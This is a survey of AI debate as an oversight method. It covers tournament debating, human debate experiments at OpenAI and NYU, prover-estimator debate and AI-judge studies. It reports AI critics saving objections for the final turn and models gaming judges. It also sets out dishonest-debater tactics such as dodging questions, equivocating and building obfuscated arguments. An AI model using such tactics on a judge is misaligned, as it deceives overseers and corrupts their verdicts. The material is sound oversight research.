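The critics' best example comes from American Parliamentary debate, where the proposing team may choose its own motion and prepare in advance. *Speculations on improving debating*, a post by a former debater, says that many teams choose motions almost too obviously true to debate, yet the opposing side wins a majority of rounds. An even win rate is usually explained by balanced motions, but these motions aren't balanced. The former debater concludes that debaters can find holes in practically any argument. However, the post gives no figures, and judges may be compensating for what they see as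 an unfair choice of motion. A proper test would need motions with known answers, assigned to equally skilled teams, and judges trying to decide what is true.

### MacAskill's criticism and the reply

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, criticised competitive debating in 2017 as the opposite of how people should reason. *What Our Politics Needs Now* (Limberg and Barnes, 2019) quotes his complaint that "rhetoric tends to take precedence over evidence and logic". MacAskill proposed "anti-debates", in which participants begin by stating their views. Judges then score them on how broad their arguments are, how well they understand the opposing view, how appropriate their confidence is, and how willing they are to change their minds.

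A British Parliamentary debater published a reply that separated the question of whether a debate finds the truth about its motion from the question of whether debating teaches people to think better. The reply was mostly about the second question. The debater argued that having to defend assigned positions makes people less sure of their political opinions, more open to strange ideas and clearer in conversation. On the first question, the debater suggested only that a person assigned to a side may find arguments that a neutral person would miss. The debater did not discuss the harms of debating, and so did not try to settle whether anti-debates would be better overall.

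In the comments, one reader objected that time limits favour arguments that debaters can make quickly. Familiar arguments need less explanation, which encourages other debaters to use them too.

Schwardmann and colleagues tested how being assigned a side affects debaters' beliefs. They surveyed 473 debaters at four tournaments and paid them for accurate answers. Before a debate on free movement in the European Union, for example, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35 per cent of British survey respondents saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. At the start of the tournament, the debaters who would later support a motion and those who would oppose it had the same average beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, each group's beliefs had shifted towards facts that helped its side, and the groups' average estimates differed by about seven percentage points.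 After the debate the gap was still about five points, even though both groups had heard the same arguments.

More experienced debaters showed about half as much of this bias in their factual beliefs, but they were just as likely as others to overrate the strength of their assigned side. Making the accuracy prize ten times larger had no clear effect on either bias.

The study supports MacAskill's worry that arguing for a side distorts judgement. It also gives the reply some support, because debaters knew more arguments for the other side after debating, and the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters narrowed. Judges at the two online tournaments, who had no side to defend, did slightly better on the factual questions than the debaters. The researchers questioned the judges only before the debates, so the results can't show whether listening to both sides made them more accurate.

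Anti-debates would also give competitors new scoring rules to exploit. A debater who earns points for changing their mind could start with a view they don't hold and then abandon it. Limberg and Barnes suggest awarding points for questions meant to understand and deducting points for questions meant to attack, but the penalty could discourage debaters from exposing false claims. An AI system trained on such a score might learn to appear open-minded without being so.

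### The 2026 exchange between former debaters

In the May 2026 post, the former policy debater proposed using tournament rules to fix a problem in AI debate. Lennie Wells and a colleague at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had presented work on a method in which one model proposes an answer, another criticises it and a judge decides. The critics had learned to save their most valuable criticism for the final turn, when the proposer couldn't respond.

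The author pointed out that policy debate already deals with this by banning new arguments in rebuttals and reversing the speaking order. Cross-examination could also help expose deception and bad citations. Developers could train a separate model for each speaking role, rerun debates with the sides swapped, and replace time limits with text limits. The author doubted the last idea because models might respond with a compressed, inhuman language, much as people respond to time limits by spreading. A full policy format might also cost more to run than existing methods.

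Africa replied that competitive debating is more informative about how AI debate could fail than about how well it could work. He compared training AI debaters to how human debaters adapt to judges, and said he had seen something similar in a few of his own experiments. AI debaters also tend to agree with each other too readily. Training them to be aggressive might fix that, but could spread unwanted behaviour or encourage judge hacking. He added that many human debaters have become unpleasant after years of competing.

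The author agreed that policy debate's plans and counterplans are ridiculous, and said every debater would admit it. But people have spent decades refining the game's rules against players who try to exploit them. AI models were exploiting the rules of AI debate, so the author thought those refinements were worth studying. Africa answered that heavy training would make AI debates look very different from human ones. Extra roles and rules could make the method harder to analyse mathematically and weaken the benefit of self-play, so they would need a strong justification. The author suggested measuring a tournament-style method against a simpler one.

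Ethan Elasky, a former debater who now works on AI debate, agreed with Africa and made a more fundamental objection. Human debaters must present their whole case in the constructive speeches, but in theoretical work on AI debate, the case may be far too large to write down, and the debaters explore only the part in dispute.

In the prime-number game, for example, Alice can defend a count for a million numbers in about twenty rounds. If she had to present her whole case first, the obvious way would be to go through all million numbers, and doubling the range would double the work.

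Elasky said that requiring complete written cases limits debate to a complexity class called MA, which contains problems where a judge with limited time can check a complete written proof, using some random choices and accepting a small risk of error. Researchers believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE, the class that the 2018 game can reach with perfect players. But Elasky noted that Beth Barnes expected the first practical AI debates might well use complete written arguments. If so, tournament experience would be more relevant to early systems than to the theoretical ideal.

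Elasky also thought competition had damaged the human debate formats. In policy debate and Lincoln-Douglas, a one-on-one format in which Elasky had ranked highly, almost nothing remained fixed except the two sides, the speech times and a resolution that debaters often ignored.

Even so, one of Elasky's own remedies for withheld criticism closely resembles the tournament rule. Each side would have to set out its complete case, and any later argument would have to respond directly to something new. The judge could find this hard to enforce, because a critic can disguise an old objection as a response to the latest statement. A strict ban on new objections would also punish an honest debater who discovers a real flaw late.

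A second remedy, suited to debates that explore a tree of claims, is to let either debater give up some of its reward for another round. Suppose a win earns ten points and each extra round a debater requests deducts one from its reward. If Bob makes a false objection in the last turn, Alice should request a round to answer it whenever doing so raises her chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. Bob can request rounds too, so this favours honesty only if further argument tends to expose lies. Elasky's third suggestion was to have both debaters speak at the same time, though they could still save arguments for the final turn.

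The author accepted the point about trees of claims and admitted not having known about the earlier research. The author wrote that there was perhaps nothing more to learn from these imperfect games, but still saw their failures as a reason to improve the rules rather than return to simpler ones.

Nobody in the exchange offered measurements. The two sides agreed on more than it first appeared. All three participants expected debaters to exploit the rules, and Elasky proposed a version of the tournament ban. They disagreed mainly about whether rules designed for people would be useful once AI training had found new ways around them.

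Critics who say debate rewards tactics over truth are left with a narrower objection, that skilled competitors learn to give judges whatever wins, whether or not the motions are balanced. Self-play doesn't prevent this, because both copies of the system can learn the same trick. AI systems can also practise far more often than any student debater.

Whether a debating trick helps the side defending a false claim depends on who can use it. If buzzwords impress the judge equally from either side, they mostly add noise. A final speech with no reply is more dangerous, because the opponent can't expose a false claim made in it. Developers can look for such tricks by regularly including questions with known answers and checking whether the judge picks the wrong answer more often as training continues. Tournament organisers can't do this with most of their motions, which they choose because both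 sides have a reasonable case.

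## Debates between people run as tests of AI debate

Researchers who stage their own debates can choose questions with known answers and tell one debater to argue for a wrong answer. If judges pick that answer too often, the researchers can work out why and change the rules.

### Experts arguing before a lay judge

Irving and Askell began with informal debates among colleagues. In one game, described in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see. The debaters could draw rectangles to show where an ear or a wall was, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest debater usually won by narrowing the disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the picture. But the judge could also expose the liar by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people describe a real picture faster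 than they invent one. An AI system might do both equally fast, so Irving and Askell didn't know whether the honest debaters' success would carry over to debates between AI systems.

The next debates were between experts in theoretical computer science. One was about whether two classes of problem, P and BPP, are probably the same. Unlike P, BPP allows the algorithm to make random choices and occasionally get the answer wrong. The judge, a layperson, said very little and sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never found out.

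In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The debaters argued over how fast a quantum computer could solve satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". Both believed the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of inputs, *N*, but the dishonest debater claimed about *N*² steps were enough, or only 10,000 for a hundred inputs.

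The honest debater pressed the liar to specify one operation in the supposed algorithm. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the honest one quoted the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to one. The liar's operation broke that rule. All the judges picked the honest debater, including people who only read the transcript afterwards.

The judge's questions may have affected the outcome, but the topic had changed too, and two debates are too few to tell which mattered. Irving and Askell offered the transcript only as an illustration.

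### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019 a team at OpenAI took up the work full-time, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. The team drew most of its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. For example, if an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water and then melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? It stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight.

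At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of people who had read only one explanation, or none. The workers rushed, so the team switched to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on a single debate.

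The team then dropped the statistical comparison and aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, taking no more than ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, so a small improvement over some other method wouldn't have been enough.

Dishonest debaters won partly by dodging questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant and added a new question. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions had gone unanswered.

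Dishonest debaters could also control how the problem was framed by breaking it down in a misleading way and then making statements that were individually true. If the honest debater spent the debate attacking this account, the judge never got a good alternative.

Barnes and colleagues responded with a stricter format:

1. Both debaters present an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims in at most 250 characters.
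2. Each then raises objections to the other's argument, again at the same time.
3. Each debater accepts or contests the objections to their own argument.
4. One contested objection becomes the only subject of the next round.
5. The last round settles the whole debate, so the judge has only a narrow dispute to decide.

Like the prime-number game, this lets the honest debater keep challenging a false claim until the judge can check it. To make the test harder, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which contested objection to pursue.

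The first two steps are symmetric partly because of a warning from competitive debate. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger had worried that attacking and defending might not be equally easy, a known problem in policy debate, where the rules give the two teams different jobs. The OpenAI team had already seen honest debaters do badly when they could only attack, and also worried that speaking first or last might give an advantage. So the team had each debater build a case and attack the other's.

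*Debate update*, a December 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes later fixes to the debate rules. One made debaters give up a little of their score to pursue a dispute, because a dishonest debater could otherwise return to the same question forever. Elasky proposed a similar deduction in the 2026 exchange between former debaters.

Another fix changed the scoring of debaters' probability estimates. Suppose an event has a 98 per cent chance of happening, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99 per cent. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98 per cent of the time. The team instead used a scoring rule that penalises confident errors so heavily that the accurate estimate does better on average.

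The team also screened judges. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy

The new format made ambiguity a bigger problem because debaters had little space to define their terms. One debate was about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. This argument uses "the iceberg" in two different senses.

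| Meaning of "the iceberg" | "Its displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | True | Doesn't follow |
| The ice and the air inside it | False | Would follow |

If the honest debater attacked the claim about displacement, the dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice. If the honest debater attacked the conclusion, the dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air. Honest debaters tried to explain the switch to the judge, but this didn't work reliably in so few characters.

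To solve this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater cross-examine a copy of the opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "displacement" covered the ice alone or the ice and the air. If the copy says the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the conclusion. If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. The honest debater can also ask several copies the same question and show the judge any contradiction. The judge reads only the answers that a debater quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

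In theory, cross-examination expands the set of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. This again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also report that the rule seemed to help in several practical examples, but give no measurements.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the team devised two substitutes. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters could return to the original statement, agree on its meaning and replay the debate from there, or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. The first method depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back.

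The rule might also make AI training unstable. Copies of the dishonest debater need to give matching answers without letting the opponent predict them, but the opponent is a copy of the same system. Barnes and colleagues compared this to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which two teammates must make the same move but can't agree on it in secret. They suspected that the game has no equilibrium for training to settle into.

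In court, lawyers cross-examine witnesses rather than each other. A witness has usually prepared for the trial, remembers earlier answers and may see where the questions are heading. Courts have partial equivalents to the AI rule: they often keep witnesses outside while others testify, to stop them from matching their stories, and they let lawyers confront a witness with an earlier statement. But a lawyer can't go back and ask a new question of the witness as they were before the trial began. Policy debaters question each other, though they too know how the round has gone so far.

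Because of these differences, the courtroom record is weak evidence for or against OpenAI's rule. Kovera found that cross-examination didn't help jurors notice flaws in an expert's methods, but the rule is only meant to make a debater commit to one meaning.

### Why questioning doesn't cure obfuscated arguments

Cross-examination works when the dishonest debater is withholding something they know. Obfuscated arguments are a different problem because neither debater knows where the error is.

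Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether two pipes would squirt water equally far. She was confident that, ignoring friction, they must, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe would squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't say which step failed.

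Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making such arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater has to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that nobody in the debate knows to be true or false, and argues:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Exactly one of these steps is false. If *A* is false, the error is in step 1. If *A* is true, the error is in step 2, because *F* is false. The honest debater knows there is an error but can only guess which step contains it.

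The dishonest debater can then defend each step in the same way, using new statements whose truth nobody knows. This produces four steps, exactly one of which is false. After ten levels there are 1,024 steps, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2 per cent chance of finding it.

Cross-examination doesn't help, even when the meaning of each step is clear, because the dishonest debater can answer every question consistently. Questioning a saved copy of the debater can't reveal where the error is, because the copy can't locate it either.

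Sometimes the judge might recognise this kind of argument. Suppose a mathematical test shows that a very large number has prime factors other than itself. The dishonest debater argues that it has none, claiming that there is no such factor below some value and none above it. To know which claim is false, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which may be practically impossible. But the honest debater could explain this difficulty, so that the judge doesn't treat the failure to find an error as a sign that the argument is sound.

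There was no such warning in the physics arguments, because the honest ones were also long and a single mistake could upset them. Two of them already had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. In those two, the debaters' largest disagreement about any of the smallest claims was between near-certainty and 96 per cent confidence, a difference too fine for most judges to assess.

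Honest debaters can't always give their real reasons, because experts can know far more than they can prove to a layperson. For example, a physicist may reject an approach because similar ones have gone wrong in hundreds of earlier problems. To persuade a layperson, the physicist has to replace that experience with a long chain of explicit steps, which may be as hard to check as a dishonest debater's argument. This is a serious problem for the hope that lay judges can decide between experts.

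Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. That is worrying, but it doesn't show how often such arguments would win. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and the researchers replied that they hadn't tested this systematically.

### Making the other side find the error

In the earlier rules, the honest debater has to find the error in a dishonest argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reverses this. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

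In the example above, Bob could give *A* a 50 per cent chance of being true, and give step 2 no chance of being true if *A* is true. Alice doesn't know whether *A* is true, so she can't say whether 50 per cent is too high or too low, and Bob can defeat her argument without finding the false step. He is a little like a defence lawyer, who can win by showing that the prosecution's case leaves room for doubt, without proving which witness is wrong.

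Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain the scoring in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In each round, the judge checks whether Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims fit the probability he gave to the larger one. Alice gains points if they are inconsistent in the way she predicted, and loses points if her prediction was wrong. The stakes more than double each round, and in the final round the judge decides directly whether the remaining claim is true.

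If Alice is lying and can't find a mistake in Bob's probabilities, her predictions are no better than chance, so her gains and losses average about zero. If Bob is lying, his probabilities must conflict with the truth at some point, at the latest when the judge decides the final claim. An honest Alice wins that round, which is worth more than all the earlier ones combined.

The method also lets Bob defeat a true argument by doubting each part a little, unless the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. For example, if an argument has nine independent steps that must all be right, and each is 99 per cent likely, the argument has a 91 per cent chance of being right. If Bob lowers each step to 90 per cent, that chance falls to 39 per cent. But an argument that needs only five of nine independent pieces of evidence to hold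 up is still more than 99.9 per cent likely to succeed when each piece is 90 per cent likely to hold up.

Prover-estimator debate therefore suits conclusions with plenty of independent evidence, provided the judge can tell whether the evidence is independent. It suits a mathematical proof poorly if one bad step would ruin the proof. Where Alice can't find a stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. Their guarantee also requires Bob to have about as much computing power as Alice. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

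Barnes admired the mathematics but wrote in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the method didn't solve her original examples. A judge can always avoid obfuscated arguments by rejecting anything that might be one, but the problem she posed was to do this without also rejecting correct arguments that are long and fragile. She suggested that some of the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, so stable arguments may be more common than those debates implied, though how common is still an open question.

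### Reading tests without a benefit

Other researchers used reading comprehension instead of physics, which makes it easy to give debaters information that the judge lacks. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used roughly 5,000-word stories, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one. Writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers were harder to defend.

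The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They alternated between three conditions. On one set of questions, about half the total, they chose correctly 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent when they also had quotations that the writers had picked out, and 71.7 per cent when they had both the quotations and the arguments. The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a later survey said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

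Parrish and colleagues thought that the arguments might have failed because neither writer responded to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment, which added a rebuttal to each argument. The team hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per decision. Judges could decline to answer. When the incentive to decline was weak, answering was the better choice if they were at least 60 per cent sure, and when it was strong, if they were at least 75 per cent sure. The table gives the judges' second decisions. Judges who had been shown arguments made these decisions after reading the rebuttals.

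| Incentive to decline | What judges saw | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak | Story, quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong | Story, quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. One rebuttal each had not made debate useful on this task.

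### Competitive debaters against a lone adviser

The strongest evidence that an opponent helps comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a New York University study by Julian Michael and colleagues. Between February and August 2023, 19 people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team. Most of the others were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

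The debaters read a science fiction story that the judge couldn't see. They could quote short passages from it, and the software marked these as genuine. After both debaters gave opening statements simultaneously, the judge could ask questions, state a probability for each answer, and continue the debate for as long as it seemed worthwhile. The judge saw the debaters' statements only when both were ready, because liars often took longer to write.

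In consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer. The adviser could write and quote twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge got as much material as in a debate.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
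| Average gap between confidence and accuracy | 11 points | 17 points |

The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5 per cent, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

In consultancy, where the judge heard from only one adviser, advisers who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In debate, where someone always defended a wrong answer, that answer won 16 per cent of the time. In about half of the mistaken judgments in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, evidence that an honest opponent could quote in a debate.

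Judges were better calibrated in debate, meaning that their confidence was closer to their actual accuracy. They were still too confident when they felt nearly certain. When they put their answer at 95 per cent or higher, they were right 88 per cent of the time. The researchers scored them with the formula

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability they gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they asked to continue. A judge who says 50 per cent and stops immediately scores −1. One who gives the right answer only 10 per cent scores about −3.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average was −0.89 in debate and −1.24 in consultancy. By this measure, judges would have done better to skip consultancy altogether, and even debate gave them only a small gain.

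Many of the mistakes in debate look fixable. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater left out important evidence from the story. In 25 per cent, the judge decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. But more skilled debaters would also be better at lying, so removing the honest side's mistakes might not raise accuracy as much as these figures suggest.

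The experiment also tested the 2018 idea that a single exposed lie should lose the debate. The researchers didn't tell judges to follow this rule, because even honest debaters sometimes misread the story. Judges still usually turned against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This sometimes led them to the wrong answer, for example when a dishonest debater convinced them that the honest one had lied. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

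The study has weaknesses. The researchers added consultancy only in June, when the group of participants had changed somewhat and had more experience. The result was barely significant after they allowed for differences between judges (*p* = 0.0487). Judges also began with no opinion about these fictional stories, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate can overcome a prejudice, which Thibaut, Walker and Lind had tried to find out in their courtroom experiment.

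### Why the reading experiments disagree

The New York debates differed from Parrish and colleagues' experiments in several ways that probably helped. Debaters had to defend their claims for as long as the judge wanted, so they couldn't count on a lie going unanswered. Judges could ask about whatever confused them. They couldn't look at the story, so they had to rely on the debaters, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim it and ignore the arguments.

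The experiments also compared debate with different alternatives, so both results could be right. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help someone who already has the story and well-chosen quotations, while the New York experiment tested whether two opposing advisers are better than one. Nobody in New York judged from the quotations alone, so some of the 84 per cent may be due to quotations that would have persuaded judges without any argument, much as strong physical evidence may account for many correct verdicts in court.

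The New York team didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Their debaters could often settle a dispute by quoting a sentence. The OpenAI debaters couldn't settle a dispute about a physics concept that way. The New York result is therefore encouraging for questions about documents, but much less so for questions that depend on long chains of expert reasoning.

In the 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving said that experiments since the original proposal had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. The UK AI Security Institute, where he then worked, hoped to see more experiments with human participants. Barnes wanted these to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and to aim for very high reliability. She argued that an experiment that only has to beat a baseline needs many debates, which pushes researchers towards cheap and shallow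 ones. The New York judges scored 84 per cent, below OpenAI's target of 90, although they judged different questions and had no ten-minute limit.

Jacob Pfau, who took part in the same discussion, suggested a debate over whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters, not the judge, would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking its steps wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to explain why the textbook's approach is more natural, the kind of expert judgement that Barnes's physics debaters had found hard to justify to a layperson.

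## Experiments with AI debaters and judges

Researchers have tested AI debate both at the time of use and in training. At the time of use, a judge reads a debate and decides whether an answer is right, much as a jury decides a single case, and the debaters learn nothing from the verdict. In training, the verdicts become rewards, so the debaters can learn over thousands of debates what persuades the judge, as competitors on a debating circuit adapt to their judges over the years. The 2018 proposal concerns training, but most published experiments have tested debate at the time of use.

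### A critic at the time of use

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak model judge a stronger model's work. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution, decides whether it agrees and gives its reasons. The judge, a weaker model that can see both the problem and the solution, then decides whether the solution is right. The consultancy condition has no critic. Because the proposer always defends an answer it chose itself, consultancy is a tougher baseline here than in the New York experiment, where half the advisers had to defend a wrong answer.

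The researchers used 976 programming contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. They could check every solution automatically.

Plain accuracy would flatter a judge who approves everything, so Elasky and colleagues used a score called macro-F1. For verdicts of "right", the F1 score is

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*),

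where *a* is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *b* the number of wrong ones it accepts and *c* the number of right ones it rejects. Macro-F1 averages this with the matching score for verdicts of "wrong". If 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 60 per cent, but its two F1 scores are 0.75 and 0, so its macro-F1 is only 0.375.

The last two columns below give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

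| Debater and judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

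Debate raised scores by about 14 to 16 points in three pairs and had no reliable effect in the other two. Measured by plain accuracy, those gains were smaller, between 8 and 11 points. Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions.

One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help. The program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree of *n* points, branching down from a single root, whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. With three points there are only two possible shapes:

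| Shape | Subtree sizes | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Root with two points directly below it | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Chain of three points | 3, 2, 1 | 6 |

The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when every point except the root is directly below the root. The proposer's program rejected a request as impossible only if *s* was smaller than *n*, so it would try to build a tree with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, although no such tree exists.

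Elasky and colleagues recount in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that, without a critic, the judge traced the program on the sample inputs and one trivial case, drew up a table of checks and approved it. The critic then pointed out the true minimum and gave an input that would break the program. The judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the case *n* = 3, *s* = 3, and rejected the solution. The critic had reduced a judgement about a whole program to one small calculation, as the honest debater does in the prime-number game.

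In another case, the smaller gpt-oss judge failed to use an equally good objection. The proposer's program worked for every *n* from 1 up but printed 4 when *n* was 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for *n* = 0, which the program didn't contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. Elasky and colleagues say that judges of this kind treat criticism as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to check. Kovera's jurors made similarly poor use of the flaws that opposing experts pointed out.

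In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The two causes occurred together, so five pairs can't show which matters more.

### How much of the gain comes from debate

The result for the Qwen code pair depends on how the researchers instructed the judge. Their original instructions made the judge so suspicious that it rejected many correct solutions in the consultancy condition. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy, and debate's advantage fell from 14 points to 7.3.

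In June 2026 the team added mathematics problems, and debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of these gains came on mathematics, where the smaller gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 with consultancy and 0.746 with debate. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, with nobody arguing for or against it, so the critic had only made up for the proposer's advocacy, which had misled the judge. In the three pairs that gained from debate on code and puzzles, debate also beat showing the judge the solution alone, by 15 to 19 points.

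In the June version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues are also less confident that judges check what critics tell them. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. Even so, they now think judges probably often rubber-stamped the critic's claims. That is hard to reconcile with the 98 per cent checking rate for this pair on code, unless much of the checking was as superficial as the judge's first look at the tree program.

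If the judge mostly copies the critic, its verdict is only as trustworthy as the critic. One commenter objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", because the critic is free to agree with the proposer. This critic is more like a court-appointed expert, who gives an independent opinion, than a lawyer, who represents a client. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version isn't adversarial and said they want to train models on both kinds of debate.

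Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' scores in the pairs that benefited. The judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. By contrast, a policy debate round spends 20 minutes on rebuttals, and the final speeches often decide the outcome. But the critics in the experiment had not been trained to win debates, so they had not learned the kinds of bluff that a rebuttal would need to expose.

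In earlier experiments, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debates about stories that only the debaters could read. AI judges picked the right answer 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, contrary to what critics of competitive debate would predict. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser, when that adviser had to defend an assigned answer. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, comparisons between debate and a judge answering alone gave mixed results. Like the human experiments with reading tests, these results suggest that debaters help most when they can give the judge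 evidence the judge would not otherwise see.

Debate can also score badly when the researchers' answer key is wrong. In an earlier experiment by Elasky's team on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges who saw a debate approved 90 per cent of the solutions that the key marked as wrong, compared with 30 per cent when they saw the solution alone. The team traced this to errors in the tasks and their tests. One test required three files in the same folder to have the same name, which no file system allows. Debaters could truthfully defend a sensible program that failed such a test, and the judge's approval then counted as a mistake.

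### Human judges who already trust the system

Jurors are supposed to begin without an opinion about the defendant, but people who check an AI system often expect it to be right because they know it usually is. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how this expectation affects human judgement when the system is in use.

In one experiment, 106 freelancers each received 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first stated how confident they were in each answer, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

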